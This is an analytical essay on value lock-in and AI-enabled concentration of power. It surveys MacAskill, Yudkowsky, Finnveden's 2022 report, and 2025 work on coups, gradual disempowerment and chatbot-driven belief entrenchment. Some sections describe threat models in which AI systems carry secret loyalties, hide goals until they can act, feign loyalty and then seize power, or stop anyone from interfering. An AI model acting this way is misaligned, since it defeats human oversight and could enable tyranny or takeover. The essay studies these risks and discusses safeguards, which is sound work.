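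He thinks conquest may be the most likely way for one value system to take over the world. But a culture can also spread by attracting immigrants, coping better with a new environment, or having more children. Once only one value system remained, it would have no competitors to displace it.

MacAskill prefers what he calls a morally exploratory world. If lock-in is unavoidable, he wants open-minded values to win over narrow and unreflective ones. He thinks it would be even better to transparently remove the risk of lock-in altogether. Flawed human values would then not become permanent, and nobody would have to fear that a rival would lock in its values first. Without that fear, countries and companies would have less reason to neglect precautions against an AGI takeover or to use military force to stay ahead. This second benefit depends on trust, since a country that doubted that the risk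 was gone would still have a reason to race.

Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, traces this preference to uncertainty. Future people may disagree with us and will probably have greater insight, so MacAskill wants to leave them as many options as possible. He favours free speech and political experiments, including charter cities, which set many of their own laws. He wants values to spread by persuading people through reason, reflection and empathy. He writes that a high birth rate or fast economic growth does not make a society morally superior.

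It is unclear how much openness remains to protect. Schliesser points out that MacAskill himself describes the present as a time of "homogeneity" with a "single global culture". If MacAskill is right, some of the options he wants to preserve may already be gone.

### The long reflection

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life and a good society would be. People would take irreversible steps, such as locking in values or settling other stars, only after this period. He thinks the reflection would be worth spending many centuries on.

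The delay would use up little of the time available. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill uses a cautious estimate that the Earth will remain habitable for humans for perhaps 500 million years. 1,000 years of reflection would take up 0.0002% of that time.

Keeping the period of reflection safe would be harder. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 years of reflection, humanity would have to keep the risk of a catastrophe or a seizure of power at about 0.01% a year. Someone would have to prevent wars, stop any group from settling space early, and eventually decide that the reflection was finished. Anyone with that much power could also end the reflection if they disliked its conclusions. This is close to Hanson's objection that the reflection might cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

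This difficulty is part of MacAskill's lock-in paradox. He argues that doing nothing would not keep the future open, because if cultures were left to compete, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried hardest to eliminate their rivals would eventually suppress the rest. A permanent guarantee of free speech might prevent this, but it would have to hold even against a majority that wanted to abolish it. Schliesser thinks history should make people reluctant to be "on team lock-in" at all.

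### Coherent extrapolated volition

Nearly two decades earlier, Yudkowsky (2004) worked on a similar problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asked what goal to give a superintelligence so that it would help people without preserving its programmers' moral mistakes. Others had suggested programming AI with a short list of moral principles, but he complained that none of them had planned for the possibility that the list was wrong. Slavery had once seemed normal and harmless, and he expected that some common practice today would horrify later generations in the same way.

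Yudkowsky distinguishes what people choose from what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision, while giving him box B would follow what Yudkowsky calls his "volition". The AI he proposed would apply this idea to morality. It would model everyone alive and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

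The AI would give less weight to a wish that was hard to predict, that contradicted the person's other wishes, or that the person could not understand today. Yudkowsky also suggested that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. The AI should not fill the world with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. He soon decided that these rules might not belong in the AI's starting design, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace that design with a better one.

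Yudkowsky intended the starting design to be replaceable. The AI would first work out what people, on reflection, would want in place of that design. They might want a different AI, a legislature or a constitution, or they might want the system to shut down. He tried to keep anything irreversible out of the starting design, including a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

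But he didn't oppose permanent rights. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would add a bill of rights, perhaps one that nobody could ever repeal, though he objected to letting a few programmers write it.

As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. But he noted that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A Last Judge who was disgusted by the future might have found a real error, or might just have old-fashioned views.

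The essay describes a goal but not how to build an AI that would pursue it. Yudkowsky called parts of it obsolete in the essay itself and warned that he might abandon the whole idea within a year. Its lasting contribution to the lock-in debate is the suggestion that a powerful AI could have a stable purpose without a fixed list of values.

### A ban on slavery written in 1750

When these authors describe a good kind of lock-in, they have different things in mind:

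- **Fixed content** makes a particular rule permanent, such as a human right.
- **A fixed procedure** makes a way of deciding permanent, such as voting or moral reflection.
- **A bar on further lock-in** stops anyone from making anything else permanent.

Lock-in can involve fixed content, a procedure or a prohibition. Karnofsky's example of human rights is fixed content, while coherent extrapolated volition is a procedure that can replace itself. MacAskill's long reflection needs both a procedure and a prohibition. Finnveden and colleagues mention all three kinds.

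Suppose that reformers in 1750 control the kind of AI-based institution that the 2022 report describes, and use it against slavery. They think slavery is wrong but otherwise share the views of their time. Those views were very different from ours, as the notes to What We Owe The Future show. English law punished sex between men with death, universities admitted almost no women, and less than 1% of people lived in a democracy even in the early nineteenth century. The notes also quote the historian Adam Hochschild, who wrote that well over three quarters of people alive at the end of the eighteenth century were in some form of slavery or serfdom.

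If the reformers lock in only a ban, they prevent enormous suffering and leave later generations free to change everything else. The weak point is their definition of slavery. They might leave out serfdom or allow slavery as a punishment for crime, as the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution did in 1865. If they stored their own minds to judge difficult cases, those judges would probably not regard forced marriage as slavery, though the modern estimate MacAskill cites of 40.3 million people in slavery includes it. Later lawmakers could ban forced marriage separately, so a narrow definition would do limited damage. But if the definition were so broad that it outlawed something good, nobody could ever correct it.

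The reformers could instead make voting permanent and leave slavery to the voters. If they also made the electorate of 1750 permanent, the ban would last only as long as propertied men supported it. If the electorate could grow, it might eventually include everyone, but voters could bring slavery back in the meantime. A process like Yudkowsky's would count everyone from the start, including people in bondage, who were probably a majority. It might well produce a ban without the reformers' help. But a serf might not have objected to the enslavement of strangers, and nobody can be sure what he would have concluded after reflection.

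The reformers could instead ban all lock-in through an ordinary law. Nobody could then preserve the death penalty for sex between men forever. But slavery lasted for thousands of years without lock-in, and under this law it could return for thousands more. The enforcers would also have to distinguish permanent arrangements from merely popular ones.

| What the reformers make permanent | Could slavery return? | Could later generations correct the reformers' other views? |
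|---|---|---|
| The ban alone | Only in forms that the definition missed | Yes, unless someone else locks those views in |
| Voting, with the electorate of 1750 | Yes, if propertied men wanted it | Only if propertied men agreed |
| Voting, with an electorate that can grow | Yes | Yes |
| A process based on everyone's extrapolated wishes | Only if those wishes allowed it | Yes, if reflection led people to reject those views |
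| A bar on all lock-in | Yes, but not permanently | Yes |
| The ban and a bar on any other lock-in | Only in forms that the definition missed | Yes |

The ban works best when combined with a bar on any other lock-in, which is close to the recommendation from MacAskill's paradox. But the example is biased in favour of fixed content because it uses a rule that almost everyone now accepts. The reformers would have been just as confident about other rules, and if asked for ten, they might have included permanent protection for the established church.

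Even a good rule can become outdated when circumstances change. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)*, MacAskill discusses a charity for Scottish people in London. Its mission made sense four hundred years ago, when Scots there were poor immigrants, but makes less sense now. He calls this the "dead hand problem" and recommends aims flexible enough to survive such changes. The problem is less serious for prohibitions than for missions, because a ban on slavery does very little harm once nobody wants to own slaves.

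### Who decides

Schliesser objects to the word "we" in MacAskill's statement that "we should push" for open-minded values. He says that MacAskill and his movement presume to act, at least in part, as humanity's legislators without consent from living or future people. Schliesser accepts that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal. But he argues that people have a strong interest in not having to help pursue ends they find repugnant, and he expects that many would find MacAskill's views on human enhancement, for example, repugnant.

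Schliesser also thinks MacAskill's openness has limits. MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values, but Schliesser argues that accepting deep moral disagreement also means tolerating closed-minded people who don't want to explore. Schliesser predicts that people who feel ignored will become indignant and resist.

Nobody can get consent from future people, whether a policy locks something in or leaves it open, so that part of the objection applies to every long-term policy. The objection is much stronger for people alive now, because they can be asked. A small movement that designed a permanent order without asking them would be doing what Finnveden feared, even if the order protected free debate.

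Yudkowsky insisted that an AI's programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To explain why, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear that a mistake of theirs could ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would refuse to obey the Qur'an, so the best advice he might accept is to distrust his present views and extrapolate the wishes of all humanity. Yudkowsky concluded that the al-Qaeda programmers should follow this advice themselves.

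The argument can persuade only people who think they might be wrong. A ruler who is certain of his values, or who wants to own the world, has no reason to accept it. Yudkowsky knew this and set such people aside. He also admitted that the programmers' decision to leave everything to humanity "is still a decision".

### Whether procedures are neutral

A procedure can favour some values over others without mentioning any of them. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* identifies MacAskill's programme with liberalism, and credits recent moral and material progress to institutions such as free speech, free markets and religious tolerance. Someone who believes that scripture has already answered the main moral questions might think centuries of open debate would lead people astray. MacAskill could reply that this person would be free to argue for scripture during the long reflection,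 but they may not want the answer to depend on who argues best.

Coherent extrapolated volition has the same difficulty. One questioner was uncomfortable that a majority could override a right he considered inalienable. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn about such a right only from the people who believed in it. If most of humanity still rejected the right after reflection, Yudkowsky saw no way to guarantee it without taking over the world.

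He was also asked why the AI should not just give each person what they want. He answered that humanity could move from a collective process to an individual one, but not back. An individual process would permanently fix the rules for how people affect one another, and the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first attempt.

The collective process could take irreversible steps too. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation. He called it "a real possibility" that they would vote to exclude the other 20% from all later decisions. He still refused to prohibit this in advance, because any correction might also block something better than he could foresee.

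No procedure is neutral, but some commit people to much less than others. A rule that everyone's wishes count still requires a decision about whether "everyone" includes infants, animals and copied minds, but it leaves far more open than a detailed moral code would.

### Whether moral reflection converges

Who founds a lasting institution would matter much less if everyone who reflected carefully reached the same values. Finnveden and colleagues mention two reasons this might happen, without claiming that either is correct. One is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The other is evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that agents who reason in similar ways across a vast universe should take one another's values into account, even if they can never meet.

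Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. He still expected a fair amount of agreement, because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because the wishes of peoples who hate each other tend to cancel out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. If humanity's wishes remained too contradictory, he wanted the AI to stop safely and visibly. He allowed programmers to try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, but thought they should never force an answer.

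MacAskill's example of a Nazi victory illustrates how hard it would be to tell whether a society had converged on the right values. If people living after that victory would have been pleased with their moral progress, then people who are pleased with the result of a long reflection might also be wrong. Agreement between societies that started with very different values and reflected separately would be better evidence than satisfaction with the result, so even someone who expects a single right answer has a reason to preserve diversity for a while.

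Partial agreement may be more realistic than full agreement. People who never agree on the best society might still agree that slavery and extinction are terrible. Reflection would then support permanent prohibitions more strongly than it would support any detailed plan for the future.

### Human rulers and misaligned AI

Karnofsky's main example of lock-in is a human-like authoritarian leader of a community of digital people. He noted that misaligned AI could remove the same sources of change, but focused on digital people to keep the discussion simple. He still ranked misaligned AI as one of the two issues that most deserved attention.

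The 2022 report focuses on institutions whose AI systems do what their founders intended. It discusses misaligned AI mainly as the likely result if alignment fails, a prospect Finnveden described to Future Matters as worrying. Someone who read only the report's detailed scenarios could easily underestimate this concern.

MacAskill discusses both the danger that people might use AGI to extend their own values and the danger that one or many AI systems might take over. He doesn't think a takeover would require a sudden jump in intelligence. He connects the two dangers in his argument about racing, because countries that fear domination by a human rival may take fewer precautions, which makes it more likely that no human stays in control.

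In 2004 Yudkowsky was far more worried about accidents than about tyrants. For example, an AI that learned to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought an AI built by terrorists would probably fill it with tiny copies of the Qur'an. But he thought well-meaning researchers with plenty of money were much more likely to cause such a disaster first. He considered it harder to give an AI a goal that wouldn't lead it to wipe out humanity than to choose something good for it to do. He wrote that it was premature to argue about what the AI should do before anyone had solved the harder problem.

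In his view, no good form of lock-in is possible until people can control AI. But the same control would help a dictator, so solving alignment would not settle whose values prevail. MacAskill later took up this point in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought. He granted that human-directed futures might resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-directed ones, but argued that they would still probably differ dramatically in value.

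## What later work on power concentration took over

If people learn to align AI, a small group that controls it might impose its own values on everyone else. The 2022 report explains how such a group could stay in power, but not how it would gain power. Several works from 2025 address that question or describe how humanity could lose control without anyone seizing it.

People who think about the same technology can reach similar conclusions independently, so a resemblance to the early lock-in texts doesn't show that they influenced a later work. A shared author, a citation, an acknowledgement, or a premise that clearly comes from an early text would be better evidence of influence.

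### Evidence of influence

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden, has the closest connection to the 2022 report. Finnveden was the lead author of that earlier report. *AI-Enabled Coups* cites it for the claim that the leaders of a coup might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue their goals.

William MacAskill's interest in Riedel's notes led to the 2022 report, though he did not write it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which Forethought published in August 2025, he calls the report the best discussion of lock-in he knows and restates its main argument.

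Both links are within a small group of people. Forethought's *Carl Shulman* page lists the 2022 report among the organisation's articles, and Davidson and MacAskill both work there. The early authors and their colleagues evidently still found the argument useful, but that doesn't show that it persuaded anyone else.

Formation Research is better evidence of wider influence, because it was founded to study lock-in. Its founder has thanked Finnveden and Riedel for conversations and feedback. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder traces the idea of AI lock-in to Bostrom in 2005 and to MacAskill.

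The connection is much weaker for two other works. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could gradually lose their influence as AI replaces them. None of the six worked on the 2022 report. They cite Bostrom and Ord on existential risk, but cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the idea that states treat citizens well partly because they need them. They also cite a 2016 work by Hanson, presumably *Age of Em*, which shaped Karnofsky's picture of digital people. That shared source could explain some of the resemblance.

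In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study whether chatbots entrench their users' beliefs. They take the term "lock-in" from Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) and an earlier paper of Qiu's, and do not thank any of the early lock-in authors. Qiu was in contact with Formation Research, whose founder also thanked him, but this shows only that people working on lock-in knew one another.

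| Work | Author in common with the 2022 report | Stated debt | Premise in common with early texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Finnveden | Cite the report on permanence | AI can replace a ruler's human supporters |
| MacAskill | None | Praises the report and retells its argument | AGI can preserve and enforce values indefinitely |
| Formation Research | None | Thanks Finnveden and Riedel | An AI system or an ageless ruler could keep control indefinitely |
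| Kulveit and colleagues | None | Cite Bostrom and Ord on existential risk | AI can end institutions' dependence on people |
| Qiu and colleagues | None | Credit other writers for the term | Beliefs can become very hard to change |

### Coups without human supporters

Finnveden and colleagues argued that AGI could free an institution from its dependence on human supporters. Davidson and colleagues apply the same idea to seizing power. They argue that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation even a dictator now needs.

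The 2022 report uses this premise to explain why a regime with loyal AI would not have to fear its own army, while the 2025 report uses it to explain why a leader would not need to win over an army before a coup. Both can be true, since AI soldiers that obeyed a president could protect him from his generals and also help him abolish elections.

The premise alone would not prove influence, because Dafoe had already written in 2018 that autonomous weapons might let a dictator rule without the consent of officers and soldiers. The shared author and the citation are much stronger evidence.

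The 2025 report adds an account of how a group could gain power. Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders might openly make an institution's AI systems obey them personally.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone might build AI systems that appear to serve the public but really serve a small group.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people might be the only ones able to use AI that far exceeds human experts at strategy, weapons research or cyber offence.

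One of their scenarios shows how loyalty to a leader could arise without anyone plotting it. During a confrontation with a rival power, a military buys robots to replace its soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict. The robots might then carry out an illegal order.

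If an AI company had replaced most of its researchers with obedient AI systems, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Fewer people would be there to notice or report it. Davidson and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers trained models to hide a goal until they could act on it, but these experiments don't show that anyone could keep a loyalty hidden through several generations of models and careful testing.

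The argument in the 2022 report requires only roughly human-level AI. The coup report focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, and on how many such systems one company could run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, a company could probably afford to run between a million and ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers.

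About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The estimate of extra workers is very uncertain, with a low end a quarter of that number and a high end 2,500 times as large. But far fewer people work in any single field, such as military research, so even the low end of 5 million extra workers would be an enormous advantage there.

They also discuss physical work, which a ruler would have to automate to rule without any human supporters. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could reduce this to less than $1. Robots would still have to become much more capable to match people at every task.

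### How a coup could become permanent

Davidson and colleagues give three reasons to worry about what might follow a coup. The leaders could replace even their closest allies with AI, which would remove any remaining restraint and could lead to atrocities. If the coup happened in the country leading AI development, they might go on to dominate the world. They might also stay in power indefinitely. Only this last reason depends on the 2022 report's argument. Even if the leaders could not stay in power indefinitely, a coup would still be illegitimate and could kill a great many people.

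The 2022 argument also requires the institution to be dominant, and the coup report keeps this condition. A coup in one country would therefore not be enough for lock-in. Suppose the leaders of a successful coup had a 50% chance of dominating the world, then a 50% chance of keeping their AI systems loyal, and then a 50% chance of wanting a permanent order. Only one in eight such coups would lead to lock-in. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the probability of a coup should not be confused with the probability of lock-in.

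Alignment matters more to whether a coup lasts than to whether it succeeds at first. Davidson and colleagues think that someone might take power with AI systems that only appeared to be loyal, and hold it until the systems seized it for themselves. A would-be dictator could thus unintentionally cause a misaligned takeover by giving AI control of the army and removing the people who might have stopped it.

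Later work also considered shorter timelines than the early texts did. In 2021, Karnofsky thought transformative AI was about as likely as not by 2060. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They argued that safeguards had to be ready before AI could meaningfully help with a coup, so work on them had to start immediately.

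### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to forbid their systems to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties, and protect them from misuse, even by senior executives. They also want independent groups to have access to the same capabilities as company leaders. They say governments should increase their oversight, avoid putting all advanced AI development into one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and ensure nobody can command enough military AI to take over.

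Davidson and colleagues also recommend buying military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal supplier could not carry out a coup. The 2022 report suggested that an institution could use several providers for the opposite purpose, to make itself harder to overthrow. Both suggestions fail if all the suppliers have the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the underlying AI to come from different projects too, because one project that supplied everyone could corrupt every system.

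Both reports also face the problem that no law or constitution covers every case, so someone has to decide what an AI system should do when the text is unclear. In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues favoured a central interpreter because it could prevent conflict between parts of an institution. The coup report warns that a committee with this role could itself take power if all AI systems deferred to its rulings.

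Courts don't have this much power today, because soldiers and officials would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government. AI systems could predict what a committee acting in good faith would decide, but "good faith" is hard to define. They could follow the author's intentions, but the author might have intentions that nobody else could see in the text. Or they could judge for themselves what the text reasonably means, but they might then act on a loophole. Davidson and colleagues don't settle on one answer, but they recommend testing a very large number of unusual cases in advance.

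"AI-Enabled Coups" argues that countermeasures could reduce the risk of these coups to very low levels, but accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of them on the way to taking power. Its best argument for acting early is that today's leaders don't know who would win a future struggle, so even a powerful person might prefer rules that stop everyone to a contest that a rival could win. This argument works only while nobody is confident of winning.

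### From ten years in power to a million

MacAskill's 2025 essay is about what could happen after a group has gained power. He responds to people who think that, apart from extinction, the effects of present actions will "wash out" over time. He mainly replies by applying the 2022 report's argument to an AGI that enforces a constitution. The original AGI could be reloaded to check that its successors have not drifted, which he compares to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

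MacAskill adds an idea he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a world government can make itself secure for only 10 years. It might use that time to secure the next 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. Its leaders would not need the technology for permanent rule when they first took power.

At this rate, 17 periods would cover a million years. A government with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have about a 42% chance of surviving all 17, and one with a 99% chance would have about an 84% chance. Even a constant 99% chance would not make the government permanent, because the risk would accumulate over time. For the government to last indefinitely, the risk would have to keep falling from one period to the next. If it began at 5% and halved each period, the government would have about a 90% chance of lasting a million years, and about the same chance of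 never failing.

The calculation shows that a regime with short-term security could become permanent, but not that one period of security usually leads to another. Many past rulers used their time in power to prepare to keep it, and still lost it. MacAskill's argument depends on AGI making each new period easier to secure than the last. His argument resembles the 2022 report's suggestion that an institution could become stable gradually, but is more specific about how one period of security would help produce the next.

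MacAskill also gives more attention to changing people's values directly. A ruler who could design the population would not need to watch it, because he could create people who wanted him to rule. Values could also become entrenched without a dictator if individuals altered themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubting his religion, and others might come under social pressure to make themselves permanently hold the approved opinions of their time.

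Like Karnofsky, MacAskill considers a world in which nobody wins because space settlements are so easy to defend. He adds that settlement could begin surprisingly soon after a rapid improvement in AI, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would probably take no more than a few hours of the sun's total energy output. Auctioning the stars would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever could launch first.

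He is more willing than Finnveden and colleagues to say that lasting effects are likely. He thinks events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, and he expects most of this reduction to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The one-third estimate is his own judgment, not the result of a model. He cites Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100.

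Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes this essay, ends with proposals for keeping options open, including preventing autocracy after AGI, governing the settlement of space, slowing the rapid improvement of AI, and making commitments explicitly temporary. An expiry date could stop an emergency treaty from becoming a permanent world order. But escape velocity is a reason to be careful even with temporary arrangements, since a government with ten secure years could use them to keep the arrangement from expiring.

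### Losing influence without a ruler

The scenarios so far mostly involve someone who wants power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control permanently even if nobody tried to take it from them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and the systems depend on people to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate control, but is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

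In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Companies produce coffee because people want it, and people can pay for it mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work, the workers' income would go to whoever owned the AI. If the workers' share fell from 60% to 6%, people who lived on wages would lose more than half of all national income, unless they owned shares in AI companies or the government redistributed the money.

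The same could happen to citizens' political influence. States have educated their people and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and had an army of robots would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might also lose influence over culture if AI systems produced and spread most stories and ideas. An ideology that spread among machines could then survive even if it destroyed its human followers, which in the past would have limited its spread.

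Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to regain influence they had lost to AI, because each loss would make the others harder to correct. Voters might want to tax AI companies, but the companies could use their wealth to influence voters and politicians. Firms that kept humans in charge might lose business to firms that didn't. Aligning each AI system with its owner would not solve the problem, since every owner might still face pressure to hand over more decisions.

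The outcome could be comfortable at first. In what the paper calls "relative disempowerment", people would remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they could no longer afford land, energy or food, because AI systems would use these resources more profitably.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weakest in its claim that people's loss of influence would be permanent. People who owned AI companies might keep their influence after they stopped working, as investors do now, and a state could still choose to protect its citizens when it no longer needed them. The paper shows that the usual incentives would weaken, but not that people would lose their influence in every society. Its argument is strongest if competition is intense and humans can't oversee decisions made at machine speed.

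Disempowerment would also differ from value lock-in, because humans might permanently lose control while the values guiding the machines kept changing. Under the 2022 report's definition, this would be a lock-in of human powerlessness but not necessarily of values. It is closer to Karnofsky's picture of a future determined by competition, or to Bostrom's "whimper", than to a dictator storing his values in an AGI.

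*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while humans lose power. The scenarios in the coup report and the 2022 report also require AI that can replace people, but a coup could follow soon after such AI arrived. A gradual loss of influence takes longer, so there is more time for a war or a long pause in AI development to interrupt it.

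The 2026 paper contrasts the gradual scenarios with conventional accounts of sudden AI takeover, in which it includes works by Bostrom, Ord and Karnofsky. This division leaves out people using obedient AI to make their own rule permanent, which much of the early lock-in literature was about.

### Lock-in through chatbots

Qiu and colleagues also describe lock-in without a ruler, but in their case people lose the ability to correct false beliefs. Developers train chatbots on what people say. The chatbots repeat popular beliefs to users, who become more confident in those beliefs, and developers then train new models on what those users say. People may treat a chatbot's answer as independent confirmation when it partly repeats their own opinion.

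The mathematical model has one AI and a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy but unbiased measurements. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and everyone then updates on its report.

The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust one another. If N is the total number of agents, including the AI, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, the critical quantity is:

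(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Each time the group's recycled confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by some factor. If that factor is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while the evidence from measurements grows only in proportion to time, so the group becomes certain of whatever its early opinions happened to suggest.

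With 100 people and one AI, the critical quantity exceeds 1 if both weights are above 0.1. With a million people, both weights need only be above 0.001. Qiu and colleagues caution that large groups don't automatically become locked in, because people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

The result shows only that the group will not settle on exactly the right number, not how far off it will be. If thousands of people began with independent and unbiased opinions, their average might be very close to the truth. The danger is greater if most people start with the same mistake. In this model, lock-in lasts only while trust stays high. If people came to trust the AI much less, the feedback would weaken and new evidence would eventually correct them. The 2022 report, in contrast, describes a regime that could actively prevent such a correction.

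Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with language models. One hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with different opinions on a political or social question, taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people updated their opinions after consulting it. Opinions moved towards one extreme on all four questions. When the question was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier from the US Supreme Court, the average opinion began near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale and ended at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

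This shows that the loop can produce agreement, but the conditions made agreement likely. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence. The same model also played every role, so some of the agreement may reflect the model's tendencies. Real people differ much more and talk to one another.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They removed messages that seemed to come from automated applications and extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the rest. They arranged them in a tree and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. A short distance meant that people were writing about a narrow range of ideas. Their main test used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics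 or religion.

| Test | Result for value-related concepts |
|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over time among GPT-4 users? | Yes |
| Did it fall over time among GPT-3.5 users? | No, it rose |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new model version replaced an old one? | Yes, for all three replacements studied |
| Did the most active users become less diverse after a replacement, allowing for other factors? | Probably, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) |

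The downward turns are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because most other influences on users would not change suddenly on the same dates. Some results depended on how the researchers measured diversity. In the test on active users, all six measures fell, but only two fell by a statistically significant amount. Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They recommend randomised experiments.

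The data is also weak evidence about lasting beliefs. People who write to a chatbot about fewer political ideas have not necessarily changed their minds, and a year is much too short to show that a change is permanent. The study's main contribution to the lock-in debate is a process that researchers can measure before any AGI exists. It doesn't test the claim that AGI could preserve values for millions of years.

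### Formation Research's threat models

Formation Research went through the early texts and tried to reduce their scenarios to a short list. It arrived at four:

- An AI system pursues a goal and prevents anyone from interfering.
- A malevolent person rules indefinitely with the help of AI, either by not ageing or as a brain emulation.
- A group with enough power settles some feature of the world, or competition or war settles it.
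- An ideology that rejects reason stops moral and intellectual progress.

The first two come almost directly from Bostrom, Riedel, MacAskill and the 2022 report. The last reflects a 2024 conversation with Finnveden, who suggested that some people might refuse to let further thought change their ideology. They might also press one another to prove their devotion by having their AI systems filter out any information that could change their minds. Such a society could lock itself in without a dictator, much as MacAskill later suggested.

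In the same conversation, Finnveden mentioned that a large group might find it easier to agree on fixed rules for the future than on a way to keep revising them, and asked why. His question matters for the compromise between great powers that the 2022 report describes, because a permanent agreement would be less dangerous if the parties could agree on how to change it.

Formation Research also added its own routes to lock-in. So many people might rely on one AI system that whoever controlled it could influence them all, or people might become too dependent on AI to manage without it. It also proposed tests for whether a language model could contribute to lock-in. Its ranking of scenarios by severity, likelihood and how soon they could happen doesn't include numerical probabilities, so the ranking is more useful for deciding what to study than for judging how likely lock-in is.

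### Why attention grew after 2023

Four of these works appeared between January and August 2025. The early texts alone can't explain that timing, because Karnofsky's essays and the 2022 report had been available for years by then.

Faster AI progress is the most convincing explanation. Davidson and colleagues justify their report partly by the possibility that AI could surpass experts within five or ten years. AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, also introduces Davidson as someone who worked on how quickly AI might improve and turned to coups more recently. Someone who expects one company to pull far ahead of its rivals has reason to worry about who runs it, even if they have never read about lock-in.

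MacAskill's interests also changed. In an interview after *What We Owe the Future*, 80,000 Hours remarked that he had greatly reoriented his work, and wrote in a heading that he now worked only on AGI. This change helps explain why he returned to the lock-in argument in his 2025 essay.

Current politics may also have contributed. The coup report cites research on how elected leaders weaken democracy from within, and one of its scenarios involves a popular president who fills the government with loyal AI systems. MacAskill lists Russia, China, India, Hungary, Turkey and Belarus as countries whose leaders have recently entrenched or extended their power. These examples show that the authors had current politics in mind, but not that it led them to write. Davidson and colleagues say their analysis applies to both democracies and autocracies.

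New researchers brought in ideas about how power shifts and beliefs spread, mostly from outside the early lock-in literature. The coup report relies on political scientists who study why coups succeed, Kulveit and colleagues use economics and theories of cultural evolution, and Qiu and colleagues build on studies of echo chambers and of how people copy one another's judgments.

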